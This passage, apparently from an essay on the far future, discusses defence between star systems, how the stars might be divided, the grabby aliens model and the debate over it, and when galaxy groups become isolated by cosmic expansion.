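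Wrecking a star system therefore looks much easier than capturing one. The difficulty of capture may not protect a defender, because the star and most of the system's matter would survive an attack, and the attacker could send settlers later. The threat of retaliation might deter such attacks if the victim had hidden weapons and could tell who had fired. It would work less well among thousands of colonies, because any of them could have launched the projectile long before it hit.

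As on Earth, a star system with many equally rich neighbours would need a very large defensive advantage to hold out against all of them. Distance would help the defender, since neighbours on opposite sides of the system might need decades to agree on a joint attack. But nobody has good evidence of how large the defensive advantage between stars would be.

If defence did prove strong enough, who ended up owning the stars would depend heavily on how governments first divided them, even if later trade or gifts moved some systems to new owners. MacAskill considers three methods. If each star went to whoever reached it first, the most powerful groups at the start of settlement would keep their advantage. An auction would favour the richest. Governments could instead agree on a principle of fair division, but they might choose a bad one.

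Even a lead of a few months could be decisive if whoever reaches a star first keeps it. If two powers had equally fast ships and one launched to every star four months before the other, it would arrive four months earlier at each, whether the star was the nearest or 50,000 light years away. Strong defence, which lets several rivals survive on Earth, could therefore let one power keep nearly everything when they compete for the stars.

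This race would be almost entirely unnecessary. The expansion of the universe carries about three galaxies a year permanently out of reach, or one in several billion of those still reachable. Waiting a thousand years would lose less than a millionth of the total, and waiting a million years would lose about 0.02%. Humanity as a whole would therefore lose very little by spending centuries deciding how to divide the stars, but a government that expected its rivals to launch first could not safely wait that long.

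### When might aliens arrive?

A power that controlled every human settlement could still meet an alien civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues treat this as the main exception to their argument, since aliens might already be stronger than any human institution at first contact.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of when this might happen. It models "grabby" civilisations, which all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, prevent new civilisations like ours from appearing there, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. The model has three parameters, each estimated from something we can observe.

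One parameter in the model is the number of "hard steps", the very unlikely developments that life must go through to produce an advanced civilisation. If there are *n* of them, the chance of completing them all within time *T* is proportional to *T*^*n*. When all the steps are completed in time, they tend to be evenly spaced, so the gaps in Earth's history help to estimate their number. Out of a total of 5.4 billion years, life took about 0.4 billion to appear, and about 1.1 billion remain in which Earth can support complex life. The shorter gap suggests about 12 steps and the longer one about four. Hanson and colleagues use six as a cautious middle value for the exponent.

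With an exponent of six, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most civilisations should appear around those stars in the distant future. Humans therefore seem to have arrived surprisingly early. In the model, this is because grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, and a civilisation can arise in empty space only before then.

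That explanation helps determine the second parameter, how often grabby civilisations appear. Hanson and colleagues assume that our own date is typical for the start of such a civilisation. The third parameter is their speed, which they infer from the fact that we see no alien territory in the sky. If aliens a billion light years away expanded at half the speed of light, their light would reach us about a billion years before they did, ignoring the expansion of space. At 99%, the gap would be only ten million years. We are therefore unlikely to see fast-moving aliens before they arrive, and speeds below about a third of the speed of light are very unlikely under the model.

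The table gives the time until our descendants first meet aliens in two of the paper's scenarios, assuming that they expand too.

| Scenario | 1% chance of meeting within | 25% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half light speed, exponent of 6 | 19 million years | 490 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| Three-quarters light speed, exponent of 12 | 6 million years | 190 million years | 880 million years |

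Aliens would hardly matter to a polity meant to last a million years. In the first scenario, the chance of meeting them averages about one in two billion a year over the first 19 million years, far below the limit of one in ten million calculated in the first section. Over several billion years, however, a meeting would be more likely than not.

The model doesn't predict what would happen after civilisations meet. In some calculations, Hanson and colleagues assume that each side stops there and keeps what it has, but only to make the examples concrete. Both sides would probably have had time to reach technological maturity, so neither would have a secret weapon that the other could never invent. The outcome would again depend on whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. If nobody could threaten occupied territory, the border might never move.

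Tristan Cook rebuilt the model with different assumptions in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* and found that whether we should expect to meet a grabby civilisation depends on how we reason from our own existence. On the "self-sampling assumption", we reason as if we were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist, and Cook gets a probability of about 85% that humanity will never encounter a grabby civilisation. On the "self-indication assumption", we also favour theories in which more observers exist, because they make our own existence more likely, and Cook finds it almost certain that there are many such civilisations we could meet.

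Cook describes two possible worlds in detail. In the first, which fits the evidence especially well, light from a grabby civilisation has an even chance of reaching Earth within 1.5 billion years. In the second, such civilisations are much rarer, and the same chance takes 20 billion years to reach. Both figures are for seeing aliens, and humans would meet them later unless they went out to find them.

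In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson attributes the disagreement to Cook's starting assumptions. In the main calculations, Cook favours few hard steps and assumes that the longest-lasting habitable planets probably survive for only about ten billion years, while Hanson puts the typical lifetime of a planet at 5,000 billion years. If the planets of long-lived stars can't support advanced life, humans aren't especially early, and aliens aren't needed to explain our timing. Hanson accepts that this is a possible alternative to his own theory.

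Their positions are closer than the 85% figure suggests. Cook finds that even on the self-sampling assumption, someone certain that planets around long-lived stars could support advanced life should expect to share the future with grabby civilisations. Most long-lived stars are red dwarfs, small dim stars whose flares may strip nearby planets of their atmospheres or sterilise them. Telescopes may eventually show whether those planets are habitable, which would do more to settle the disagreement than further argument about how to reason from our existence.

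The absence of visible aliens may also be weaker evidence than Hanson and colleagues assume. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread through space without using enough energy for telescopes to notice. Searches have found no strong evidence of a civilisation that uses the energy of a whole galaxy, but this doesn't rule out quieter ones, and the paper recommends looking for small artefacts closer to home, such as on the Moon. Hanson and colleagues allow that alien territory might look only slightly different from empty space. If so, we couldn't infer from our empty sky that alien civilisations expand quickly, and the border of a slower one might already be visible as a faint arc. A ruler who relied on seeing rivals in time to prepare could then meet one without warning.

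### When could no outsider arrive?

The accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually separate every group of galaxies from all the others. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, which contains about 55 galaxies held together by gravity. In about 150 billion years, every galaxy outside it will be so distant that no ship or radio signal could ever cross the gap. The date depends on the group's mass. *Future Evolution of Structure in an Accelerating Universe* puts this isolation at a cosmic age of 175 billion years, or roughly 161 billion years from now.

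After that, no polity could span several galaxy groups. An empire of a thousand groups would split into a thousand separate polities, even without a war, and none of them could find out what had happened to the others. If Finnveden and colleagues are right about copying, the empire's values could continue in all of them, but no single government could enforce those values across the groups.

Aliens could not invade from another group either. In Hanson and colleagues' model, each grabby civilisation eventually holds between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. So if these civilisations' borders stayed where they first met, most groups would by then lie entirely inside one civilisation's territory. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution that dominated its group at the start of this period would never face outside interference again. If several powers still shared a group, isolation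 would not end the competition among them.

To have a 90% chance of lasting until the groups separate, a polity would need to keep its average risk of ending to about one in 1.4 trillion a year. If it succeeded, it would then be safe from outsiders for a very long time, since the smallest stars burn for tens of trillions of years, about a hundred times longer than the separation will take.
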